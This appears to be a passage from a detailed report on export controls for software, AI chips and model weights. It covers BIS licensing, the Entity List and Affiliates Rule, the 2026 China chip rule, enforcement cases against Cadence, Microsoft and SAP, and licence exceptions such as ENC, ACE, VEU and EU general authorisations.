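The company applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. It gives the program's ECCN, the quantity and the price, and it names the purchaser, any intermediary, the company that will receive the program and the end user. It must also state a specific end use. "Designing blades for civil aircraft engines" would probably be specific enough, but "engineering" would not. If the company were exporting technology, it would also attach a letter explaining where the recipient will use the information and what it will make.

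A 1995 executive order sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to process the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which then have thirty days to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, an interagency committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the President. The process should take at most ninety days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers to questions.

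In practice it can take much longer. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported, citing current and former officials, that approvals had almost stopped and that tens of thousands of applications were waiting.

Officials have more ways to check the buyer than the item. They can compare the application with intelligence reports, and BIS can ask American officials in India to visit the engine maker. Licensing officials mostly rely on the applicant's description of the program. They can challenge the ECCN or ask for more technical detail, but no general rule requires anyone to install and test the program.

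The regulations also set a review policy for each type of application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the export licence unless they find a reason not to. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the facts without a presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception, and many companies don't apply. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved some AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

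BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, return it because the sale needs no export licence, or notify the applicant that it intends to deny the application. An applicant who receives a notice of intent to deny has twenty days to respond.

An export licence is normally valid for four years and covers only the transaction in the application. Its conditions might limit who can use the program, forbid its use for military engines or require reports on deliveries. The seller has to tell the other parties about the conditions that apply to them, and everyone involved must keep records for five years. BIS can also check on the buyer after delivery, though this works better for machines than for software, because an inspector can count the machines in a factory but can't easily tell whether someone has copied a program.

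### Lists, end uses and letters

The Entity List is the main reason an EAR99 program would need an export licence because of its buyer. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign party to the list if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Each entry lists the items that need a licence, often everything subject to the EAR, and the policy for reviewing applications.

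A company on the Entity List can sometimes still buy under an export licence. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported that, over about six months ending in April 2021, BIS issued 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for exports to two listed Chinese companies, the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

A sale to a buyer who isn't on any list still needs an export licence if the seller knows that the product will help make weapons of mass destruction or missiles. For China, Russia and some other countries, similar controls cover military uses and military end users. A private company can be a military end user if its work supports military uses.

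BIS can also require a company to get an export licence for particular items or customers by sending it an "is informed" letter. In May 2025, it sent such letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Cadence told investors that its letter, dated 23 May, covered chip-design software under 3D991 and technology under 3E991, two of the least restricted entries on the control list. Cadence had not previously needed a licence to export these items to most Chinese customers. It now needed one whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world.

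On 2 July, after a trade understanding between Washington and Beijing, BIS withdrew the restrictions, and the companies began restoring access for their Chinese customers. The programs had not changed in those six weeks, and most of the customers were the same. An "is informed" letter takes effect without a public notice, so a rival that hasn't received one can have different obligations for a very similar product. BIS also used an "is informed" letter for Anthropic's models in June 2026.

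### What counts as knowledge

Many end-use controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR defines the word more broadly than everyday usage does, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. For example, a sales manager who stops reading a customer's emails for fear of what they might reveal may count as knowing what they contain.

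BIS publishes a list of red flags, which are warning signs that a sale may not be what it seems. For the turbine program, these might include a buyer that has never made engines, a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder, or a buyer that turns down the training that comes with the product. A seller who notices a red flag has to investigate and resolve it, or hold off on the sale and consult BIS.

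If there are no red flags, BIS's guidance generally lets the seller rely on what the buyer says without verifying each statement, though the seller must still compare the buyer's name with the lists. Relying on the buyer's statements makes ordinary trade possible, but a buyer who lies carefully can pass the check.

A seller needs an export licence for a company on the Entity List even if the seller didn't recognise the company, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) says that when a listed company owns the buyer, ignorance may reduce the penalty but isn't a complete defence.

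### Who owns the buyer

The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed company could try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. Historically, a legally separate subsidiary was not subject to its parent's restrictions (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to change this. Under the rule, Entity List restrictions automatically extend to any company owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties in total (Federal Register, 2025). The rule also covers foreign companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List or by some parties under Treasury Department sanctions.

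The percentages work like this:

- Two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a buyer. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the buyer.
- A listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer. The rule covers the holding company and therefore the buyer, even though the listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 25%.
- A listed company owns 45% of a buyer and appoints most of its board. The rule doesn't cover the buyer automatically, because the test is ownership rather than control. A seller who knows about the board would still have good reason to be careful.

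If several listed owners together hold 50% or more of a buyer, the strictest requirements that apply to any of them also apply to the buyer, even if the owner subject to those requirements has the smallest stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) adds that BIS created a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for sellers who know that a listed party owns part of a buyer but don't know how much. The seller has to find out the size of the stake or apply for an export licence.

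The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), Federal Register document 2026-22793, extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce.

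The formal duty to resolve Red Flag 29 seems to be suspended, because in November 2025 BIS suspended all the changes that the Affiliates Rule had made, including Red Flag 29. However, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty continues despite the suspension. The difference may be small in practice, because a listed shareholder is an obvious warning sign under the older guidance.

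In December 2026, a company that is 60% owned by an Entity List company can be eligible to buy an EAR99 program without an export licence. If the suspension ends in January, the same sale may need one. BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would mean only 245 fewer licence applications, so it probably expected most sellers to respond to the rule by screening customers more carefully or refusing sales.

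### The January 2026 rule on AI chips for China

In January 2026, BIS published a rule on AI chips that requires much closer checks of both the buyer and the item than a usual licence application does. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power, below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X qualify. The buyer must be in China or Macau, and the chips must already be on sale in the United States.

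BIS estimates that its standard application form takes about half an hour to complete. An applicant under the chip rule must also submit a long set of certifications and supporting data. Without them, the presumption of denial remains.

The most unusual requirement is that an independent laboratory test the chips before every shipment. The lab has to confirm that their processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, rather than every chip. The test addresses a gap in ordinary licensing, where nobody has to confirm that the goods shipped match the description that officials approved. However, it covers only performance, so the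 lab doesn't have to look for hidden functions, for instance.

The volume cap limits sales of each chip to China and Macau to half of its sales in the United States:

aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × aggregate TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, and the American figure counts shipments from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States until the date of the application. Because every chip of one model has the same TPP, the cap in effect limits the number of chips. If a company has shipped 800,000 chips of a model to American customers, it may ship at most 400,000 to China and Macau. The applicant must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

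For the check on the buyer, the applicant confirms that the chips are not for a military or weapons-related use and that no party on the Entity List is involved. It also describes the physical security at the site receiving the chips and the recipient's procedures for screening its own customers.

Because those customers may rent computing power, the applicant must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is headquartered there. BIS can then consider companies that would not appear on a shipping document. Since November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required exporters and overseas data centres to do due diligence on data-centre customers more generally.

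If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that the recipient and its customers are barred from transferring model weights trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises the transfer. They must also be barred from giving military or listed parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

This restriction reaches unusually far for a hardware export licence. Weights that a Chinese company trains in China would probably otherwise be outside the EAR, but the company must accept a restriction on them to get the chips. Read literally, the restriction would also prevent a customer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, because the application can't name every future user. BIS did not discuss open models in the rule.

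The review depends heavily on information from the buyer. The exporter gets the list of remote users and the screening procedures from the Chinese recipient or someone else in the transaction, then passes them to BIS. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. Still, a lab in California can measure a chip much more easily than an American official can find out who is logging in to a server in Shenzhen.

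The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips. Case-by-case review is available only for direct exports from the United States to China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, officials apply a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs an export licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. The government probably favours direct exports partly to raise money. Baker McKenzie (2026) connects the rule to a 25% duty on chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, through which the government planned to collect a share of the revenue.

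### What officials approved

The public rarely sees export licence decisions, because the law protects them as confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release some of them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

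Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) compares what four of the buyers wanted with what they got, and gives the dates when the Pentagon put them on its list of Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | June 2026 |
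| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The four companies account for about 31% of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called this astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The timing weakens his criticism a little. Only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales, apart from a brief listing of the other three in February that the Pentagon withdrew. That list is also separate from the Entity List and doesn't by itself create an export licence requirement.

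*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation which found that the approved buyers and server assemblers included firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Such ties may or may not make a company a military end user under the EAR. Officials cut some requests sharply, with Alibaba getting only 8% of what it wanted, but the figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the buyers. When Congress released the Huawei and SMIC figures in 2021, BIS likewise warned that approvals alone are not enough to judge its licensing policy.

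An approval also doesn't mean a chip was delivered. According to Lau and colleagues, none of the approved chips had shipped as of May 2026. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal". Sales then grew quickly, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed H200-generation chips in China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

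The chips also need China's permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for that permission.

### Three software cases

Nobody tests software in a lab before each export, so the buyer check matters even more. That check failed in three well-documented cases, each time for a different reason.

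Cadence employees knew that Central South CAD Center was really the National University of Defense Technology. The university had joined the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components to build supercomputers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent the university software, hardware and chip-design technology on 56 occasions between September 2015 and September 2020. The products were worth $45.3 million.

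The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million* describes a conspiracy that also involved sales to Phytium, a chip company associated with the university. In May 2015, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. A computer check of the English name against the Entity List would have found no match. Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020 because of the customer's connection to the university. BIS set its own penalty at about $95 million, which partly overlapped with the criminal penalties.

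In April 2023, Microsoft settled with BIS and with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. OFAC found 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, involving about $12 million of software and services for customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. The main problem was that Microsoft often sold product licences through resellers, who did not always tell it who the final customer was. Even when Microsoft knew the customer's name, its screening sometimes missed subsidiaries of sanctioned companies and names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

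Some employees in Russia also deliberately evaded the checks. After Microsoft's screening rejected one customer, for example, they arranged orders for it under a false name. BIS's part of the case concerned seven sales in 2016 and 2017 that gave two Russian organisations on the Entity List access to Microsoft software. One was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Russian navy. Microsoft reported the violations itself and paid about $3.3 million in total, much less than Cadence paid.

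SAP, a German business software company, failed to check where its users were. According to its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, SAP and its partners released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew were fronts for Iranian businesses. Senior SAP executives knew that neither SAP nor the American company that delivered its downloads was blocking Iranian internet addresses, but didn't fix this for years.

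SAP had also bought several cloud companies. Its own audits had shown that their export compliance was poor, but it let them carry on largely as before, and about 2,360 people in Iran used their American cloud services. These users received access to the software rather than copies of it. American sanctions on Iran cover services too, so the government could pursue the case without deciding whether cloud access is an export. SAP reported the violations voluntarily, spent more than $27 million on better compliance and paid over $8 million to the three agencies involved.

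## Class-level authorisations and what they check

An application for an export licence can take months, while a popular program may reach thousands of foreign customers in a week. If every copy needed its own application, officials would spend most of their time approving harmless sales. Governments therefore authorise some classes of export in advance. Officials write the conditions once, and each seller decides whether its sale meets them. *A New License Code has been added to the AES* (2022), a notice to users of the US export filing system, reminds sellers that anyone who uses a licence exception certifies that the sale meets the exception's conditions.

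Some class-level authorisations involve an official check, usually only once. Officials may examine a product before its first export and leave the seller to check each customer, or they may approve a customer and let it receive many products. In some cases they do neither. In the United States, the seller must also follow the end-use and end-user controls, and normally can't use a licence exception to supply a company on the Entity List.

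### Encryption products and ENC

The United States regulated strong encryption software as a weapon until an executive order of November 1996 led to its transfer from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce list (Federal Register, *Encryption Simplification*, 2008). Software companies still complained that customers could buy equally strong products from foreign rivals, and the government gradually loosened the rules. New rules in January 2000, which the privacy group EPIC published as *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, let American companies send encryption products to their foreign subsidiaries without a technical review. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the waiting period for less sensitive products.

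These rules are now in licence exception ENC. Under BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, what the seller has to do depends mainly on the product:

- For some internal uses, the seller files nothing, whatever the product. It can supply a foreign subsidiary of an American company, or a private company that will use the item to develop its own products and has its headquarters in a partner country. The partner list includes Japan, Norway and most of the EU.
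- For ordinary products, the seller does the classification itself and can export immediately. It reports the product to BIS by 1 February of the following year.
- For encryption chips, cryptographic libraries, non-standard cryptography and digital forensics tools, the seller sends BIS a classification request and waits thirty days. It can then supply almost any buyer, including foreign governments.
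- For high-capacity network equipment, unpublished encryption source code, quantum cryptography and tools for breaking into networks, the seller also files a request and waits. Outside the partner countries, most government buyers of these products still need an export licence.

ENC never covers Cuba, Iran or the few other destinations in Country Groups E:1 and E:2.

A classification request includes a technical questionnaire about the encryption. BIS reviews it together with a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. If BIS hasn't objected after thirty days, the seller can start exporting, although BIS can pause this period while it asks for more information. The seller can ship most of these products to partner countries as soon as it has filed the request.

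This review examines only the item's encryption. The seller needs a new classification if it changes the cryptography or another feature that affects eligibility for ENC, such as a network device's encryption speed. Other patches, upgrades and releases don't need one. A company could therefore add a much more capable AI model to a product and keep relying on the old classification.

BIS learns about the buyers later, if at all. For the fourth group of products, and for forensics and some network analysis tools, the seller reports most sales twice a year and names the recipients. A sale on 2 January doesn't have to appear in a report until 1 August. If the seller uses a dealer, it reports the dealer's name, and adds the end user's name only if it collected that information during distribution. Free, anonymous downloads are exempt from this reporting. The annual report on self-classified products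 lists products but not customers, and BIS may not receive it until thirteen months after the first export.

In October 2014, Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary that makes operating systems for devices such as routers, agreed to pay BIS a $750,000 penalty over sales of encryption software. BIS alleged that between 2008 and 2011 the company made 55 exports, worth about $2.9 million, to government customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea. It had also supplied Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Wind River could have sold the same software to most private companies in those places under ENC, but it needed an export licence for the government customers. Officials would have seen those customers' names before the sales only if Wind River had applied for a licence. The company reported the violations itself.

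The code checker from the running example might need ENC if it encrypts the bug reports it saves. But the installed program counts as mass-market if the company sells it on its website to anyone who pays, and buyers can install it without much help and can't easily change the encryption. The company can then classify it under 5D992 and send it to Norway without an export licence or an exception. For a finished program of this kind, the company normally doesn't have to file the annual report either.

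If the company instead sells the program only through negotiated contracts, the program probably falls under 5D002. The company can still classify it and send it to Norway the same day under ENC, but has to include it in the next annual report. BIS would then know that the product exists, but not that the Norwegian accounting company bought it.

The seller would have to file a classification request if the checker also analysed traffic on the customer's network and adapted its response in real time. Because Norway is a partner country, the seller could ship the program as soon as it filed the request.

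### Intrusion tools and ACE

Licence exception ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports", came out of a long dispute about hacking tools. In 2011 and 2012, journalists and researchers found that several governments were using European companies' spyware against dissidents. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded in December 2013 by adding network surveillance equipment and products connected with "intrusion software" to their control list. Intrusion software is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, in order to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions.

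One of those entries, 4D004, covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. The members left intrusion software itself off the list, partly because people who find malicious code on their computers often need to send it abroad for analysis. But they listed the technology for developing it, which caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to show the software's maker that the flaw is real. An email explaining how that program works could count as controlled technology.

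The EU adopted the new entries at the end of 2014. In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that would have required an export licence for every country except Canada. Security companies and researchers objected strongly. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of export licences, since its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues in other countries. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws, because it was legally difficult to take the results across borders.

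Human rights groups, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, mostly argued for better drafting rather than repeal. BIS never adopted its 2015 proposal, and the United States returned to negotiate with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members kept the controls but agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack.

The amendment didn't solve a second problem, which is that the specialists companies hire to find weak points in their networks by attacking them may use nearly the same tools as criminals and spies. A technical description can't easily separate the two kinds of tools, so the American solution depends mainly on who is buying.

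BIS published its new rule in October 2021 and, after a delay, put it into effect in March 2022. The final version, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022), followed in May. Under eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the seller of a tool in 4D004 asks the following questions:

1. Is the destination in Country Group E:1 or E:2? If so, ACE is not available.
2. Is the buyer a government body in any Country Group D country? This group is much broader than D:5 and includes countries that the United States associates with missile or chemical weapons risks. ACE is usually not available for these buyers. There are narrow exceptions for police and national cyber-response teams in a few friendly countries, such as Israel.
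3. Is the buyer a private organisation in China, Russia or another country in D:1 or D:5? ACE then covers only banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies, apart from special cases such as reporting a vulnerability.
4. Does the seller know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission? If so, ACE is not available for any buyer.

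The definition of a government body is broad enough to include an airline in which a government holds 25% of the voting shares. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. This seems too pessimistic for sales to private companies in most countries, where the seller mainly has to consider how the buyer will use the tool.

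ACE requires no classification request, waiting period or sales report. A seller that ships a physical device normally enters the code for ACE in its export filing, but a download needs no filing. An American company can therefore send a hacking tool to a foreign customer by download without BIS knowing, unless BIS later asks for the company's records.

The buyer check can also change when a country's diplomatic position changes. BIS removed the UAE from both D groups it belonged to in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), so Emirati government agencies no longer fall under ACE's restriction on government buyers. In 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified Italian spyware in an attack on an Emirati activist, the kind of case that led to the Wassenaar entries. A seller with reason to expect this use still can't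 rely on ACE, but the seller alone makes that judgement.

Many hacking tools also encrypt data, and BIS treats those as encryption products under ENC. At first, ENC had no equivalent of ACE's fourth question. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that the final rule added one to close this potential loophole.

The ordinary code checker isn't specially designed for attacks, so it doesn't need ACE. But suppose the company releases a version that writes a working attack for each flaw and launches it against a chosen computer. If this version contains no encryption, it probably falls under 4D004. The company could send it to the Norwegian buyer under ACE on the day of release, without telling BIS. It could also send it to a bank in Shanghai, but not to an accounting firm there.

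If the same version encrypts its traffic, it counts as a network penetration tool under ENC, and the company must file a classification request with a technical description of the product before exporting it. The government reviews the tool only because of the encryption, which adds little to the tool's danger.

### Validated end users

ENC and ACE rely on the seller to check the buyer, whereas the government checks buyers in advance for validated end-user (VEU) status. BIS started the VEU programme in 2007, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* A company in an eligible country, originally China or India, applies for status covering particular sites and kinds of items. Officials from several departments review its business, customers and compliance record. They must agree unanimously to approve the application but can withdraw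 the status by majority vote, which is the reverse of the procedure for the Entity List.

BIS's *Validated End User Program* explains that any exporter can ship approved kinds of items to a validated end user immediately, without applying for a licence. Officials approve these kinds by their entries on the control list and do not inspect each machine or program. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required the items to be for civil use, mostly at the buyer's own facilities, and excluded items listed for missile technology or crime control reasons. Since BIS's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012), exporters have also had to give notice of these shipments.

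The best-known validated end users were foreign-owned chip factories in China. By 2023, Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian could receive certain American chipmaking equipment under that status. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end it on 31 December. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* notes that the Dalian plant was still listed under the name of Intel, its former owner.

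Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025) reported that BIS called the programme a loophole. The word is slightly odd, because officials had vetted these factories and knew broadly what they were receiving. BIS's main complaint was that foreign chipmakers had a privilege in China that American ones lacked. It said it would grant export licences to keep the factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

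The change gave Washington more control over each stage of the factories' investment. Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reported that the companies received an annual export licence for 2026. It also reported that both had tested Chinese equipment in case American restrictions tightened, although Samsung denied this. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, found that by November Washington was withholding approval for equipment that SK Hynix needed in Dalian. Under the company's old status, American suppliers could have shipped eligible equipment without seeking approval. The delay also put pressure on SK Hynix's plans for a large investment in New York.

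### Data centres and the UAE

In October 2024, BIS created a version of the programme, with unusually thorough vetting, for foreign data centres that wanted advanced AI chips. According to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, their business activities and their cybersecurity measures. They also had to accept regular reporting and inspections by US officials, and the host government might have to give assurances about how the chips would be used. BIS could limit the types and number of chips. As in the later rule on chips for China, the customer list helped officials check the companies that would rent the computing power.

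In January 2025, BIS split the authorisation into a universal version and one for individual countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the universal version would let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in many places under one approval. Under one of the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company with universal status had to give BIS sixty days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorisation. BIS could then require an export licence or add conditions.

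The November 2026 rule that removed the list entry for model weights also ended the data-centre authorisation. Holland & Knight add that BIS removed two licence exceptions for AI chips, AIA and LPP, at the same time. BIS did not remove the general VEU programme then.

A simpler system of approved buyers remains for the UAE. In July 2026, BIS created a list of organisations there that can receive advanced chips without an export licence:

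- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

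The government agencies and the eight American companies can also receive many other listed items, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The exception's conditions still apply to each shipment.

Other organisations in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has thirty days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. According to the Federal Register, the Commerce Secretary considers the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. The Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in validated end-user decisions, have no formal role in this one.

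The published entries are brief and contain no chip quota or list of each company's customers. A seller still has to consider the end-use controls, including the November 2026 control on data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise sellers to confirm that the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, because it is not enough for the purchaser to be approved.

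The approvals also partly reflect foreign policy. G42 used to work with Huawei, and its approval followed an AI agreement between the American and Emirati governments. BIS expected the July rule to save only about fifty licence applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

### General authorisations in the EU and Britain

The EU has eight general export authorisations, EU001 to EU008. The broadest, EU001, covers most of Annex I for a few close partners, including Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States. A German company with a listed program could normally use EU001 to supply the Norwegian accounting company, after meeting the registration requirements. Officials would not assess the program or the buyer first.

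EU007 is for software and technology that a company shares within its own corporate group. It covers sixteen countries, among them India, Brazil, Israel and South Korea. For example, a German manufacturer with a wholly owned engineering subsidiary in Bangalore could send it listed design software for developing a new product. The main conditions are:

- The exporter or its parent must own and control the recipient completely. A joint venture does not qualify.
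- The group's ultimate owner must be based in the EU or one of the EU001 countries.
- The recipient can use the software or technology only for the group's commercial product development, and can't share it with anyone outside the group.
- The recipient must return or delete it when the work ends, or if another company buys the recipient.

The exporter must also have an internal compliance programme, meaning procedures for following the rules and staff responsible for them. It must notify its national authority before the first use and report at least once a year on what it sent and to which companies. The authority therefore learns more than BIS does about comparable transfers under ENC, which lets a company send encryption items to an American subsidiary without filing anything. EU007 excludes the most sensitive technologies and anything related to intrusion software.

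The authorisation works well only if the ownership condition is a good substitute for checking the recipient. A parent company can usually control how a subsidiary stores its files, but it can't entirely prevent an employee from copying them. The deletion condition is also hard for an official to verify, because the company's records look the same whether someone deleted a file or moved it to a private drive.

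EU008 covers many encryption products. They must use published or commercial standards that recognised international bodies have approved, and the user must not be able to change the encryption easily. EU008 excludes products with standards designed specially for government use, as well as exports to China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and some other countries. The exporter registers and informs its national authority before the first export, and each member state sets its own reporting requirements.

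Under EU008, the exporter decides whether its encryption meets the technical conditions, and there is no equivalent of ENC's thirty-day classification requests for more sensitive products. If the encryption doesn't meet the conditions, the exporter needs a different authorisation, often an individual one, and the national authority then reviews the sale.

An exporter can't use an EU general authorisation if it knows that the buyer intends one of the weapons-related or military uses that EU law controls. If the national authority warns the exporter about a particular sale, that sale needs an individual authorisation. The authority can also bar an exporter from using general authorisations if it has reasonable suspicions about the exporter's ability to comply.

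Britain publishes open general export licences, each with its own list of items, destinations and conditions. One covers information security items. The exporter reads the conditions, registers with the Export Control Joint Unit and can usually begin exporting without waiting for a decision on the buyer or the product. Registration shows officials which companies use an open licence, but it doesn't mean that officials have approved a particular program.

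Most official scrutiny comes later, when compliance officers audit registered exporters, in person or remotely, and compare their records with the licence conditions. They might ask for the technical specification that supports a classification, or for the document in which the buyer stated the end use. They can find that a company sent software to the wrong country, but an audit can't recover it. An exporter that made mistakes may receive a warning or lose access to the open licence, and officials can refer serious cases to HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces the rules.

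In this table, "seller" means that no official makes that check before the export.

| Authorisation | Buyer check | Item check | Reports and later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENC, some internal uses | Seller | Seller | No routine reports; BIS can ask for records |
| ENC, ordinary products | Seller | Seller | Annual list of products for most that aren't mass-market; BIS can ask for records |
| ENC, more sensitive products | Seller | BIS reviews the encryption, usually for thirty days | Sales reports twice a year for many products |
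| ACE | Seller, using tests based on country and type of buyer | Seller | No routine reports; BIS can ask for records |
| VEU, general version | Officials, before approval | Officials approve kinds of items | Notice of shipments; on-site reviews |
| VEU, data centres (October 2024 to November 2026) | Officials, including a review of the data centre's customers | Officials set types and quantities of chips | Regular reports and inspections |
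| UAE approved list, for chips | Commerce Department, before listing | Seller | Export filings; BIS can ask for records |
| EU007 | Exporter, within its own group | Exporter | Notice before first use; annual report |
| EU008 | Exporter | Exporter | Notice before first use; national reporting rules |
| UK open general licences | Exporter | Exporter | Registration; audits of records |

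## The US control on AI model weights, 2025 to 2026

BIS added an entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the US control list in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the entry, and removed it in November 2026.

The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The control on weights supported the control on chips, because there is little point in stopping a rival from training a powerful model if it can get a finished one.

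### What the entry covered

4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. An operation is a single mathematical step, such as a multiplication. The count included initial training and all later stages, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and cleaning the data.

BIS showed how to count the operations for a very simple network. Each weight takes two operations when the model processes a piece of data, and four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weight. So:

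training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training data

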